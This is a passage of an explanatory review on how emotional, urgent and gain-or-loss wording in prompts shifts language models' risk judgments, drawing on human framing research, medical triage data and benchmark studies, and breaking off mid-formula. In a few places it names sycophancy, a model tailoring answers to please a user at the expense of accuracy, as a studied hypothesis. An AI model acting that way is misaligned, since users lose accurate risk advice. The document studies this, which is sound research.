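# Emotional wording in prompts and the stability of language models' risk judgments

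## Emotion, wording and risk judgment in people and in language models

Affective framing is wording that adds emotion, urgency or a positive or negative slant without changing the facts relevant to a decision. Psychologists have studied for more than forty years how wording and emotion change people's sense of danger and their willingness to take risks. Researchers now study the same question in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these chatbots about their symptoms, savings and safety, often in loaded language. The outcome studied is a model's risk judgment, which can be a rating of how dangerous something is, an estimate of a probability, or a recommendation that depends on either.

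Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had a pressing pain in the middle of his chest for twenty minutes and that it spreads to his left arm. He may report this flatly. He may add that he is terrified, thinks he is dying and needs someone to help him. Or he may add that it is probably nothing and he feels silly for asking. His age and symptoms are the same in all three versions and are enough to justify calling an ambulance, so the chatbot should recommend that each time.

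The replies can reasonably differ in warmth, length and order as long as they rest on the same judgment of the risk. The frightened man may need a short answer with the instruction at the top, while the embarrassed man may need to hear why waiting is dangerous. It would be hard to defend a chatbot that sent the frightened man to hospital but told the embarrassed man to see his doctor next week. It would be just as hard to defend one that took the frightened man's terror as a sign of mere anxiety and told him to go to bed.

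However, an emotion can itself be evidence. Panic attacks can cause chest pain, so a doctor may treat terror as a clue to the cause, and "probably nothing" may suggest that the pain is mild. Neither clue is strong enough to change the advice for the man above. With vaguer symptoms one of them might be, and then a change in the answer would not show an error. The definition of affective framing includes the condition about facts for this reason.

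Valence is how positive or negative a wording or feeling is. For example, "saved" has positive valence and "die" has negative valence. Urgency is pressure to act or answer quickly. "Please hurry" adds only urgency, whereas "the pain started twenty minutes ago" gives a fact about timing that should affect the risk judgment.

### Three manipulations

Experimenters can word a probability as a gain or a loss, assign an emotion to the model, or put the emotion in the user's own voice, as in the chest-pain messages. Researchers often group these methods under one heading, such as "emotional prompts" or "framing", although they have different human counterparts.

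When a frightened user asks a model about a risk, the user feels the emotion and the model makes the judgment. The right comparison is a human adviser, such as a physician with an irritable patient, or a juror whom the court has told to disregard moving evidence. The emotion may also signal which answer the user hopes to hear, and a model could adjust its answer to fit without changing its estimate of the danger.

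A speaker can use gain or loss wording without expressing any emotion. A gain frame states a risk as the chance of the good outcome ("90 of 100 patients survive the operation"), and a loss frame states the same risk as the chance of not getting it ("10 of 100 patients die"). Subtracting either number from 100 gives the other.

In emotion priming, an experimenter assigns an emotion to the model by writing "you are anxious" into the prompt or giving it a distressing text to read before the task. Activation steering does this without words, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken a feature such as fear. When Zhou (2026) steered a model toward fear in *FearCaut-Qwen*, the model, which grades photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings, declared more of the buildings unsafe. In the human counterpart, an experimenter frightens a person before asking for a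 judgment. Most of the psychology of emotion and risk concerns people in that position, so it is a poor guide to how an adviser should or does react to somebody else's fear.

### How a base model becomes a chatbot

Developers build most current models in stages. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text, only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with three more questions. Developers then train it on examples of instructions with good responses. Usually they also have people, or other AI models, compare pairs of answers, and adjust the network to produce more of what those judges preferred. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. A reasoning model also writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, and developers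 strengthen this by rewarding correct final answers to problems in areas such as mathematics. Sensitivity to wording could appear or disappear at any of these stages.

### Gains and losses in people

The usual benchmark for framing effects comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die; under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this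 group chose the sure programme, although both programmes save 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explained it with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A gamble that gives outcome *x* with probability *p* and outcome *y* with probability *q* has the overall value

*w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y)*,

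where *v* is the subjective value of an outcome and *w* is the weight a person gives to a probability. The value function flattens as gains grow, so saving 200 people has more than a third of the value of saving 600, and the sure programme looks better than the gamble. It flattens for losses as well. The death of 400 people therefore seems worse than two-thirds of the death of 600, and the gamble looks better. People also give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which adds to the appeal of a sure gain and to the dislike of a sure loss. If *v* and *w* were both straight lines, the frame would make no difference. The theory allows that losing a sum hurts more than winning it pleases, but no term in the formula stands for fear or anger. Some researchers have since fitted the same parameters to the choices of language models.

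The size of the effect varies widely between experiments. It was 50 percentage points in the original. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, ran a version of the problem online in which 720 people were at risk, and had participants write down their thoughts before choosing. In that experiment, 71% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 55% in the loss frame, a gap of 16 points. A model that shifts by 15 points therefore shifts far less than the 1981 students did and about as much as these online participants, so whether it is "more biased than humans" depends on which human sample it is compared with.

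Cheng, Burns and Revie (2021), in *Risky-choice framing and its null effect on integral emotions*, tested whether framing affects choices by arousing emotion. Integral emotion is emotion about the thing a person is judging, such as fear of a disease. Incidental emotion is carried over from something unrelated, such as a film seen beforehand. They expected people who took the sure option to feel more fear in the gain frame than in the loss frame, and people who gambled to feel more anger in the loss frame than in the gain frame. In a problem about home internet connections, 59% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 39% in the loss frame. In a disease problem, the figures were 76% and 23%. The framing effect appeared in both problems, but ratings of fear and anger did not differ significantly by frame or by choice. The disease aroused more fear than the internet connection (a mean of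 3.28 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale), but choices did not differ significantly between the two problems.

This is decent evidence against a large role for emotion, but only weak evidence against a small one. Participants rated their feelings after they had chosen, so they may have misremembered them. The disease study had 80 participants, and two of the four groups that Cheng and colleagues compared had only nine and ten people. Cheng and colleagues also mention a brain-imaging study that suggests emotion does play a role. In that study, people whose choices followed the frame had more activity in the amygdala, which processes emotion.

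Wall and colleagues had participants write down their thoughts, and the results suggest an explanation that depends less on feeling. People in the gain frame gave more arguments for the sure option and gave them earlier, and this difference statistically accounted for the frame's effect on their choices. In further experiments with a more vivid story, self-reported emotion varied with the frame but did not predict what people chose. In an exploratory analysis, the positive or negative tone of their written arguments did predict their choices, but it added nothing once the analysis included the order and number of the arguments. If a frame acts largely through the arguments that its words bring to mind, a system that handles only words could show the same effect.

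### Feelings about risk

Other research gives emotion a larger role. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, define affect as a felt quality of "goodness" or "badness" that marks a thing as positive or negative. According to the affect heuristic, people use this quick feeling to judge both the risk and the benefit of a hazard. The main evidence is that people who think a technology very beneficial tend to think it safe. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, found that this inverse relation was stronger under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. They also found that information about risk changed judgments of benefit and vice versa. For example, people who learned that a benefit was high lowered their estimate of the risk. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication in two large studies,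 again found a strong negative relation across three technologies. By analogy, a prompt that praises what a product can do might lower a language model's rating of its dangers.

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that feelings can differ from a person's own assessment of a risk and then drive behaviour. They distinguished anticipated emotions, such as the regret a person expects to feel after a bad outcome, from anticipatory emotions, the dread or anxiety the person feels now. Dread responds to how vivid and near a danger is, and does not track probability as a calculation would. Many people fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but feel little about car accidents. On this account, a frightened person can give a sensible probability and still act against it, which is a reason to measure a model's estimates and its recommendations separately.

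Valence alone does not predict the direction of the effect. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people, much like happy people, made optimistic estimates and sought risk. They argue that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, that anger comes with a sense of certainty and control, and that people carry this outlook over to the next judgment. In one of their studies, which used the disease problem, the sample as a whole showed the usual framing effect, but fearful people leaned towards the sure option and angry people towards the gamble in both frames. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, a national survey experiment with 973 Americans, found a similar pattern for a real threat, with fear increasing people's risk estimates and plans for precautions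 and anger reducing both.

Later, larger tests have supported only part of these findings. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four original studies with 780 participants, using a plan that reviewers had accepted before data collection. The pattern replicated for general optimism, positive events and ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for risk preference, which the disease problem measures. These three studies compared people by temperament, so they could not show that temporary fear affects risk judgments. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the fourth study, which had induced emotions.

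Dong, Dreber and colleagues (2026), in *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, tested whether emotions cause changes in risk-taking, with 7,000 people. They showed participants film clips chosen to produce calm, happiness, fear, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, then gave them a risk task with money at stake. Ratings from a separate group confirmed that the clips strongly produced the intended emotions. Risk-taking did not differ significantly between the positive and negative clips, or between the clips and no clip. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found some carryover from an emotional task to later risky decisions, but only in men. Their data also cast doubt on several previously claimed links between specific emotions and risk-taking.

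*The Cautious Smile*, a small experiment by Ng, Lim and colleagues, tested something closer to wording. It showed 399 people either a smiling or a neutral emoji on each page of a lottery task. Those who saw the smile made about 0.6 more safe choices in every ten. This is weak evidence, because the difference was significant only at the 10% level in the full sample and reached the 5% level only after the researchers excluded 162 people with inconsistent choices. Participants' self-reported mood did not explain the difference.

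By contrast, Zhou cites a 2020 meta-analysis in which fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and less risk-taking. Overall, the human evidence for a link between fear and pessimistic estimates is stronger than the evidence that leftover emotion affects choices. The human studies are less informative about integral fear, such as a man's fear about his own chest pain, because the film clips were unrelated to the gambles that followed them.

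### Why a model might copy these patterns, and why it might not

A base model learns from text that contains people's reactions to wording. Writers who discuss deaths that are certain tend to argue against accepting them, while writers who discuss lives saved tend to argue for keeping them. A model that has learned which arguments usually follow which words could reproduce the framing effect without feeling anything. Models also represent emotion internally. Zhou reviews studies in which researchers located sentiment along a single direction in a model's activations, and others in which removing selected units impaired the model's ability to recognise emotions. These studies don't establish whether these representations affect judgments about risk. Later training could add to the framing effect if the people who compare answers prefer those that match the user's mood.

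Emotion and wording may affect language models less than they affect people. The dread that Loewenstein and colleagues describe is a visceral reaction, and a model has no body to produce one and no good mood to protect. Its training text also includes many explanations of why the two versions of the disease problem are equivalent. A model may therefore recognise the problem and give the consistent answer, or repeat the famous inconsistent one, and either answer would reflect its memory of that text more than how it weighs risks. A reasoning model can also work out that 400 deaths among 600 people means 200 survivors before it chooses. Developers may also have trained a chatbot to recommend emergency care for chest pain whatever the tone of the message.

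A model that copies human reactions to emotion could also exaggerate them. Novels, news reports and psychology textbooks describe frightened people as cautious, and a model that has learned this description may behave that way when a prompt tells it to be afraid. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, participants who watched frightening film clips showed no such caution. If a model became much more risk-averse in response to the same emotion, its behavior would be closer to what people write about fear than to how those participants behaved.

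## How to test wording while the facts stay fixed

Because emotion can itself be evidence, a test of emotional wording needs a standard for when it should change a judgment.

### When tone is evidence

Suppose that 5% of the people who message a health service about a vague symptom have a serious illness. Suppose also that 60% of the serious cases write in distress, and 30% of the minor ones. Of 1,000 people, 50 are seriously ill and 30 of those write in distress, as do 285 of the other 950. A distressed message therefore comes from a seriously ill person in 30 of 315 cases, or about 9.5%. With *S* for serious illness and *D* for distressed wording, Bayes' rule gives

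*P(S | D) = P(D | S)P(S) / [P(D | S)P(S) + P(D | not S)P(not S)]* = 0.03 / 0.315 ≈ 0.095.

The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 30%, or 2, so distress doubles the odds of serious illness from 1:19 to 2:19. A calm message lowers the probability to about 2.9%. If distress depended only on the person's temperament, it would be equally common in serious and minor cases, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability should stay at 5%.

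Data from a Danish medical helpline come close to these invented numbers. In *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), 11,338 callers rated their worry from 1 to 5 before they spoke to anyone. Within 48 hours, 5.1% of all callers and 11.3% of those with maximum worry began a hospital stay of at least a day, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 for maximum worry. The odds of admission were 6.1 times as high at maximum worry as at minimum worry, or 3.1 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, the reason for calling and whether the caller was the patient.

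The drop matters for language models because a prompt may already contain facts that account for part of what worry predicts. A model that has those facts should give weight only to what the worry adds. The Danish figures may also overstate the predictive value of worry, since patients who show it openly may be more likely to be admitted to hospital.

Parental worry is stronger evidence of serious illness in some settings than in others. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at an emergency department in Riga. Parents said the illness was different from earlier ones in 83% of serious bacterial infections and 59% of other cases, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. By contrast, Monash Health's *Trust the parents* describes an Australian study of 73,845 emergency visits in which a carer's worry that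 the child was getting worse was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign. Worry can also reflect the caller's circumstances. In *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline*, high worry was associated with hospital stays, but parents with a foreign accent also often rated their worry as high.

Doctors treat a patient's manner as evidence, sometimes of less danger. In *Evaluating Chest Pain*, Birdwell (1993) randomised 44 internists to three groups, two of which watched the same actress play a patient from a script. According to Consultant360's *Chest pain*, half of the physicians suspected a heart condition when she was businesslike, and 13% when she was histrionic. An experiment with an actress can't establish whether they were right to react this way, because that depends on how often real heart patients behave like that.

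### Reading "worst pain ever"

Wording is harder to test separately when the emotional words also report the symptom. Relias Media's *Common Misdiagnoses of Myocardial Infarction* reports that in 91% of cases of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, patients called the pain severe or "worst ever". People with harmless pain also use these words, some of them routinely, so calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the rate among them.

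*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for language models, treats a patient's illness and communication style as two separate unknowns. An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose accurate reporters say "worst pain ever" in 50% of serious cases and 5% of minor ones, while habitual exaggerators say it in 90% and 75%. If the initial chance of serious illness is 5%, the phrase raises it to about 34% for an accurate reporter but only 6% for an exaggerator. If one patient in five exaggerates and the adviser cannot tell which, the probability of serious illness is about 14%.

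In this example, exaggerators are ill as often as everyone else. Their style therefore reveals nothing about their health, but an adviser has to know that style to interpret their words. Samanta and colleagues also keep style and health independent in their triage task, where urgency depends only on the condition. So a changed answer is clearly an error only when the facts can be understood from both versions. Replacing "quite painful" with "worst pain ever" changes the reported severity as well as the tone.

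### Gain and loss wording as evidence

Gain and loss frames may convey different information even when they are logically equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that any theory of rational choice must satisfy description invariance, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same decision. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie replied that the frames must also be information equivalent, which requires that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. Their reference entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team with a fixed record. People are more likely to quote the team's success rate if they think well of the team, so a listener who hears "success" learns something about the speaker's opinion.

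In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this kind of inference in two experiments with 1,593 people. The sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math" implies that boys set the standard. Readers who were better at detecting such implications were more likely to show the framing effect. Sher and McKenzie leave open whether the same explanation applies to risky choices such as the disease problem.

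A language model may have learned the same habit of inference from its training text. In an experiment the frame carries no information, because the experimenter assigns it, but the model has no way to detect that. A framing effect in a model is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than it first appears. The effect is still a problem for a patient who copied "10% chance of failure" from a leaflet and did not choose the wording.

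In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) check a model's inference against its own stated beliefs. They ask the model for its prior probability of an outcome, for the probability of the evidence if the outcome is true and if it is false, and for its probability of the outcome after seeing the evidence. They then compare the last number with the result of Bayes' rule. In a test of tone, a model that gave 5%, 60% and 30% for the first three should give 9.5% for the fourth, and an answer of 30% would contradict its own estimates. The method doesn't require an external correct answer, but a model can be consistent and still have bad estimates.

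Atwell and colleagues study users' opinions, not their emotions. As a control, they attribute the same opinion to an unnamed third party instead of the user. If the model changes its answer more for "I believe" than for "someone believes", it is responding to who holds the opinion as well as to the opinion's value as evidence. A similar test could compare "I am terrified" with a relative's report that the patient is terrified, although the relative may also be a better or worse witness than the patient.

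### The invariance condition

Most experimenters avoid these difficulties by choosing emotional text that has no bearing on the correct decision. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, state the resulting standard formally. A prompt consists of facts *x* and a narrative *n*, and *M(x, n)* is the probability that the model gives to each possible decision. For every pair of wordings *n₀* and *n₁*, a stable model satisfies

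*M(x, n₀) = M(x, n₁)*.

The condition compares probabilities because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Developers control the degree of randomness with a setting called temperature. If a model recommends an ambulance in 97 of 100 replies to the calm message, it should also recommend one in about 97 of 100 replies to the frightened message.

### Controls

Adding a plea to a prompt makes it longer, and length alone could change an answer. Chun and Elkins therefore compare each emotional passage with a neutral one whose length is within 10% of it. In their mortgage application case, they compare a hardship story with a passage about a botanical garden. This rules out length as an explanation but not relevance, since the hardship story concerns the applicant and the garden passage does not. A neutral passage about the applicant would isolate the emotion better.

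A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would satisfy the invariance condition. To rule this out, researchers add a positive control by changing a fact that should change the decision, such as moving the applicant's credit score across the lender's threshold. Stability under emotional wording is informative only if the model's answer changes in this control.

Rewriting can also alter the facts by accident. A language model told to make a complaint sound anxious might turn "sore" into "agonising", or add that the pain keeps the patient awake. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had two people check the gain and loss versions of 240 scenarios for such changes, and used a program to verify that each pair of probabilities added up to 100%. In an extension to immigration cases, Chun and Elkins left out rules with broad waivers, because a sad story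 might legitimately affect the outcome under those rules.

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite patients' messages in a more emotional or more uncertain tone, and had physicians judge both the originals and the rewrites. They then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. If a model changes its advice on those cases, a change in the medical facts is a less likely explanation. It remains possible, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, because a rewrite can make a case somewhat more worrying without changing a yes-or-no recommendation. Physicians also look steady on these cases partly because the researchers selected cases where their recommendation hadn't changed, so the subset is a poor basis for estimating how much steadier physicians are than models.

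The repeat baseline accounts for random variation in a model's replies. Suppose a model recommends urgent care for a message with probability *p*. Two replies to the identical message then disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. An experimenter who sent each wording once could easily mistake this disagreement for an effect of wording. In a follow-up test, Zhang and colleagues generated three replies to each version and found that replies disagreed nearly five times as often across the gain and loss versions as within the same version.

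Each variant also needs its own conversation. If the calm and frightened messages appear together, the model can detect that they describe the same case and make its answers match, as a person might. The test would then measure its ability to detect the pair. Zhang and colleagues sent every version as a separate query. Gourabathina and colleagues likewise showed no physician more than one version of any case.

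### Drift, flips and changes of category

Decision drift is the difference in the rate of one decision between emotional and neutral wording:

*Δ = p(emotional) − p(neutral)*.

The flip rate is the share of matched pairs in which the decision differs, whichever way it went. In this invented example, a model answers 100 cases, each in a calm and a distressed version:

| | Distressed version: emergency care | Distressed version: no emergency care | Total |
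|---|---|---|---|
| Calm version: emergency care | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Calm version: no emergency care | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The model sends 50 of the 100 patients to emergency care under either wording, so drift is zero. But 30 patients get different advice, a flip rate of 30%. The model could be taking distress as a sign of severity in some cases and of a panic attack in others, or the flips could be chance. If identical prompts also disagree 30% of the time, the flips are not evidence that wording matters. If identical prompts disagree only 5% of the time, wording does change the advice, in directions that happen to cancel.

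Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, draw a similar distinction for prompts in general. They measure the shift in how often a model gives a particular label, and separately count the examples that receive different labels under any two of their prompts. This count tends to rise with the number of prompts, because each added prompt is another chance for the labels to differ, so flip rates from a study with two wordings are not comparable with those from a study with ten.

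When a model may also answer "uncertain", Zhang and colleagues count a category change whenever the gain and loss answers differ, and a direct reversal only when one is yes and the other no. A move from "yes, have the operation" to "uncertain" is a category change but not a direct reversal. Researchers who reported only reversals would miss this change, which could matter a lot to the patient.

Checking only whether a model's most common decision changes can miss a drop in how consistently the model gives it. Chun and Elkins therefore also compute response entropy, *H* = −Σ *P(y)* log₂ *P(y)*, summed over the possible decisions *y*. With two options, a model that recommends an ambulance 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.08 bits. At 60%, the ambulance is still its most common answer, but the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

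### Better judgment or a lower threshold

If frightened wording makes a model warn of danger more often, it may have become better at recognising danger, or merely quicker to warn. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* now be the hit rate, the share of dangerous cases that the model calls dangerous, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of safe cases that it calls dangerous. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination and criterion are then

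*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*.

A higher *d′* means that the model tells dangerous from safe cases better. A higher *c* means that it demands more evidence before calling a case dangerous. Here are invented counts for 100 dangerous and 100 safe cases:

| Wording | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69 | 16 | 1.49 | 0.25 | 76.5% |
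| Frightened | 84 | 31 | 1.49 | −0.25 | 76.5% |

For the neutral wording, *z*(0.69) is 0.50 and *z*(0.16) is −0.99. Their difference gives *d′* = 1.49, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives *c* = 0.25. Under the frightened wording, the model catches 15 more dangers and raises 15 more false alarms. It discriminates exactly as well as before, but its threshold is lower. The hit rate alone would suggest an improvement, while overall accuracy is unchanged.

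A lower threshold is sometimes right. Under the theory's usual assumptions, doubling the odds of danger justifies lowering *c* by ln 2 / *d′*, which is 0.47 with these counts, almost exactly the shift in the table. So if frightened users were twice as likely to be in danger, as in the example of the vague symptom, this model would be reacting about correctly. Within the experiment the shift is still wrong, because every case appears in both wordings, so frightened wording does not predict danger.

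Small samples make both measures unreliable. A rate of 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite, so in the study of earthquake-damaged buildings, Zhou corrects any such rate by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. No false alarms among 28 buildings then becomes 0.5/29, or 1.7%, and a different correction would give a noticeably different *d′*. Zhou counts a change in *d′* of up to 0.10 as no change in discrimination. But with 100 dangerous and 100 safe cases, the standard error of a single *d′* is about 0.2 for counts like those in the table, so a tolerance of 0.10 requires a much larger test.

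### When "no significant difference" means stable

A non-significant result is compatible with no effect, but it may be just as compatible with a large one. If a model recommends urgent care in 50 of 100 replies to calm messages and in 58 of 100 replies to distressed ones, the difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +22 percentage points. That result gives no reason to call the model stable. With 10,000 replies to each wording and rates of 50% and 51%, the difference is again not significant, but the interval runs only from −0.4 to +2.4 points, which is some evidence of stability.

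In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, and accepts stability only if the whole interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points either way, the smaller experiment fails and the larger one passes. Chun and Elkins use this margin and defend it as stricter than tolerances in existing institutions, such as disagreement of about 5% between staff who triage emergency patients. Choosing the margin is still a judgment about harm, because 3 points is 30,000 people for a service that answers a million people's questions about chest pain.

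A large number of replies can also make a result look more precise than it is. Chun and Elkins calculate that with 20 replies per condition, an experiment would reliably detect only a difference of 44 points or more, so they pool thousands of replies. But 20 replies to one mortgage application are weaker evidence of a general effect than replies to 20 different applications. Zhang and colleagues account for this in their intervals by resampling each scenario together with all its replies.

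A trial at the Danish helpline, *Impact of caller’s degree-of-worry on triage response in out-of-hours telephone consultations*, shows another way to misread a null result. The researchers randomised 11,413 calls so that the call handler either saw or did not see the caller's worry rating. Seeing it multiplied the odds of a face-to-face consultation by 1.05, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.14. If half of the callers would have had such a consultation anyway, that range corresponds to anything from half a percentage point fewer to about three points more, so displaying the rating had a small effect at most. But the call handlers did not use the rating systematically, so the trial provides little evidence of what would happen if they did. The same doubt arises when a frightened message appears not to affect a model's judgment, unless the experimenter can show that the model took the emotional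 text into account.

Finally, a model can pass an equivalence test on drift even if its advice to individuals is unstable. With enough cases, the model in the 100-patient table would pass at almost any margin while still giving three patients in ten different advice. Researchers who want to claim stability for individual users also need to set a margin for the flip rate, measured as the excess over the repeat baseline.

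## Emotional, threatening and urgent wording added to benchmark questions

The easiest way to test the invariance condition is with a benchmark, a standard set of questions with an answer key. Researchers add an emotional sentence to each question and compare the model's accuracy with and without it. The sentence doesn't affect the correct answer, so a reliable change in accuracy must come from the emotional wording or from the mere presence of extra text.

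### EmotionPrompt

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called EmotionPrompt. They wrote eleven sentences, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them one at a time to the prompts for 45 tasks. They tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

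Both figures depend on picking the best of the eleven sentences after seeing the scores. These are some of the averages across the six models:

| Tasks and prompts | No added sentence | Average of the eleven sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human-written prompts | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, human-written prompts with worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
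| BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best sentence raises the score by 17% in one BIG-Bench row and 213% in the other, for a mean of 115%. BIG-Bench scores run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a human expert, so the 213% is a rise of five points from a level close to guessing. The 8% for Instruction Induction is also the mean gain from the best sentence, over four sets of prompts. With the average sentence, the mean gain would be about 2%, and GPT-4's accuracy on the human-written prompts without examples fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

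Picking the best of eleven sentences produces a gain even when none of them works. If the scores varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the eleven would on average be about 3 points above the mean. Some of the sentences also do more than express emotion. The one that did best on BIG-Bench asks for a confidence score and a brief explanation, and either request could improve an answer by itself.

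Li and colleagues had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 open questions, with and without an emotional sentence added to the prompt. The emotional versions scored higher on average, but in one of the two failures the answer used "completely" and "will not" where the original had "generally" and "may even be". Li and colleagues suggest that stressing the question's importance made the model's language more definite. Losing those hedges in an answer about a danger would change the risk judgment, although a single example can't show how often this happens.

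Follow-up studies extended the idea to negative emotion. *NegativePrompt* (2024) tried to improve performance with unpleasant sentences, including one about jealousy of other people's success. *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (2023) reported that some emotional text improves a model's performance and other emotional text, such as "Your friend Bob is sick", reduces it.

### A larger test of praise and threats

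Joshi, Sharma and colleagues tested the EmotionPrompt claim with far more data in *Sticks and Stones*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They ran 28,000 trials on five frontier models from 2026 and four reasoning benchmarks, with 12,000 trials using positive wording, 12,000 negative and 4,000 neutral. The emotional wordings came at three levels of intensity. Every question appeared in all conditions, so differences in question difficulty could not affect the comparison.

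They specified four hypotheses in advance. The central one concerned the difference between praise and threats, for which two theories make opposite predictions. If models are sycophantic, meaning they try to please the user at the expense of accuracy, praise should lower accuracy. If models perform worse under something like stress, threats should lower it. The results supported neither prediction. Accuracy differed by 0.04 percentage points between positive and negative wording, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.34 to +0.42) that excludes any difference larger than about half a point.

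With either kind of emotional wording, scores were 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral baseline of 88.9%. The difference was significant before correction for multiple tests (*p* ≈ 0.02) but not after (*p* ≈ 0.06). The uncorrected value implies a confidence interval of very roughly 0.2 to 2.5 points, so there was probably a loss, but a small one. Joshi and colleagues later added a control with irrelevant, unemotional text, and its results suggest that distraction causes the loss. They conclude that the original claim of 8% to 115% gains, which they say rested on 13 to 20 items, does not hold.

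### Six emotions on six benchmarks

Users more often express a feeling than praise or threaten the model. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of expressing a feeling by placing a short first-person sentence before each question. They had GPT-4o write one sentence per question for each of six emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise) and told it not to change any fact in the question. A typical sentence for fear was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!"

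They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with the temperature at zero to minimise random variation. In most combinations of model and task, accuracy hardly moved:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Effect of the emotional sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Very close to baseline |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | Very close to baseline |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Small shifts |
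| OpenBookQA | Common sense | Small shifts, mostly losses |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult mixed reasoning | Occasional drops for particular emotions |
| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | Widest spread, in no consistent direction |

The mathematics results also include a fourth model, GPT-OSS. Adding a fearful sentence changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.1 points, depending on the model. The largest drop for any emotion was 1.8 points, when GPT-OSS received an angry sentence. Moving the sentence to the middle or end of the question made little difference. Paraphrasing the question had a larger effect, lowering accuracy for every model and every emotion by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Since happy paraphrases also lowered accuracy, the rewriting is a more likely cause than the emotion. An experimenter who rewrites a whole message to sound frightened could easily mistake the effect of rewriting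 for an effect of fear.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the intensity on MedQA, from "I am afraid" through "I am very afraid" to "I am extremely afraid". Stronger wording produced only slight further changes, with no consistent direction across models and emotions. They also had four graduate students write emotional sentences for 250 of the medical questions, 219 of which had usable answers. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with the students' sentences as with GPT-4o's. The students' sentences were often milder ("I'm really worried about this medical situation"), and 219 questions on one model are too few to rule out a difference of a few points.

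Near-zero averages could hide gains on some questions and losses on others. To look for a pattern, Zhao and colleagues built EmotionRL, a small neural network that chooses one of the six emotions for each question. They first ran the language model on every training question with all six emotional sentences and recorded which ones led to a correct answer, scoring 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. For question *i*, they gave emotion *k* the training weight

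*wᵢₖ = exp(rᵢₖ − r̄ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rᵢⱼ − r̄ᵢ)*,

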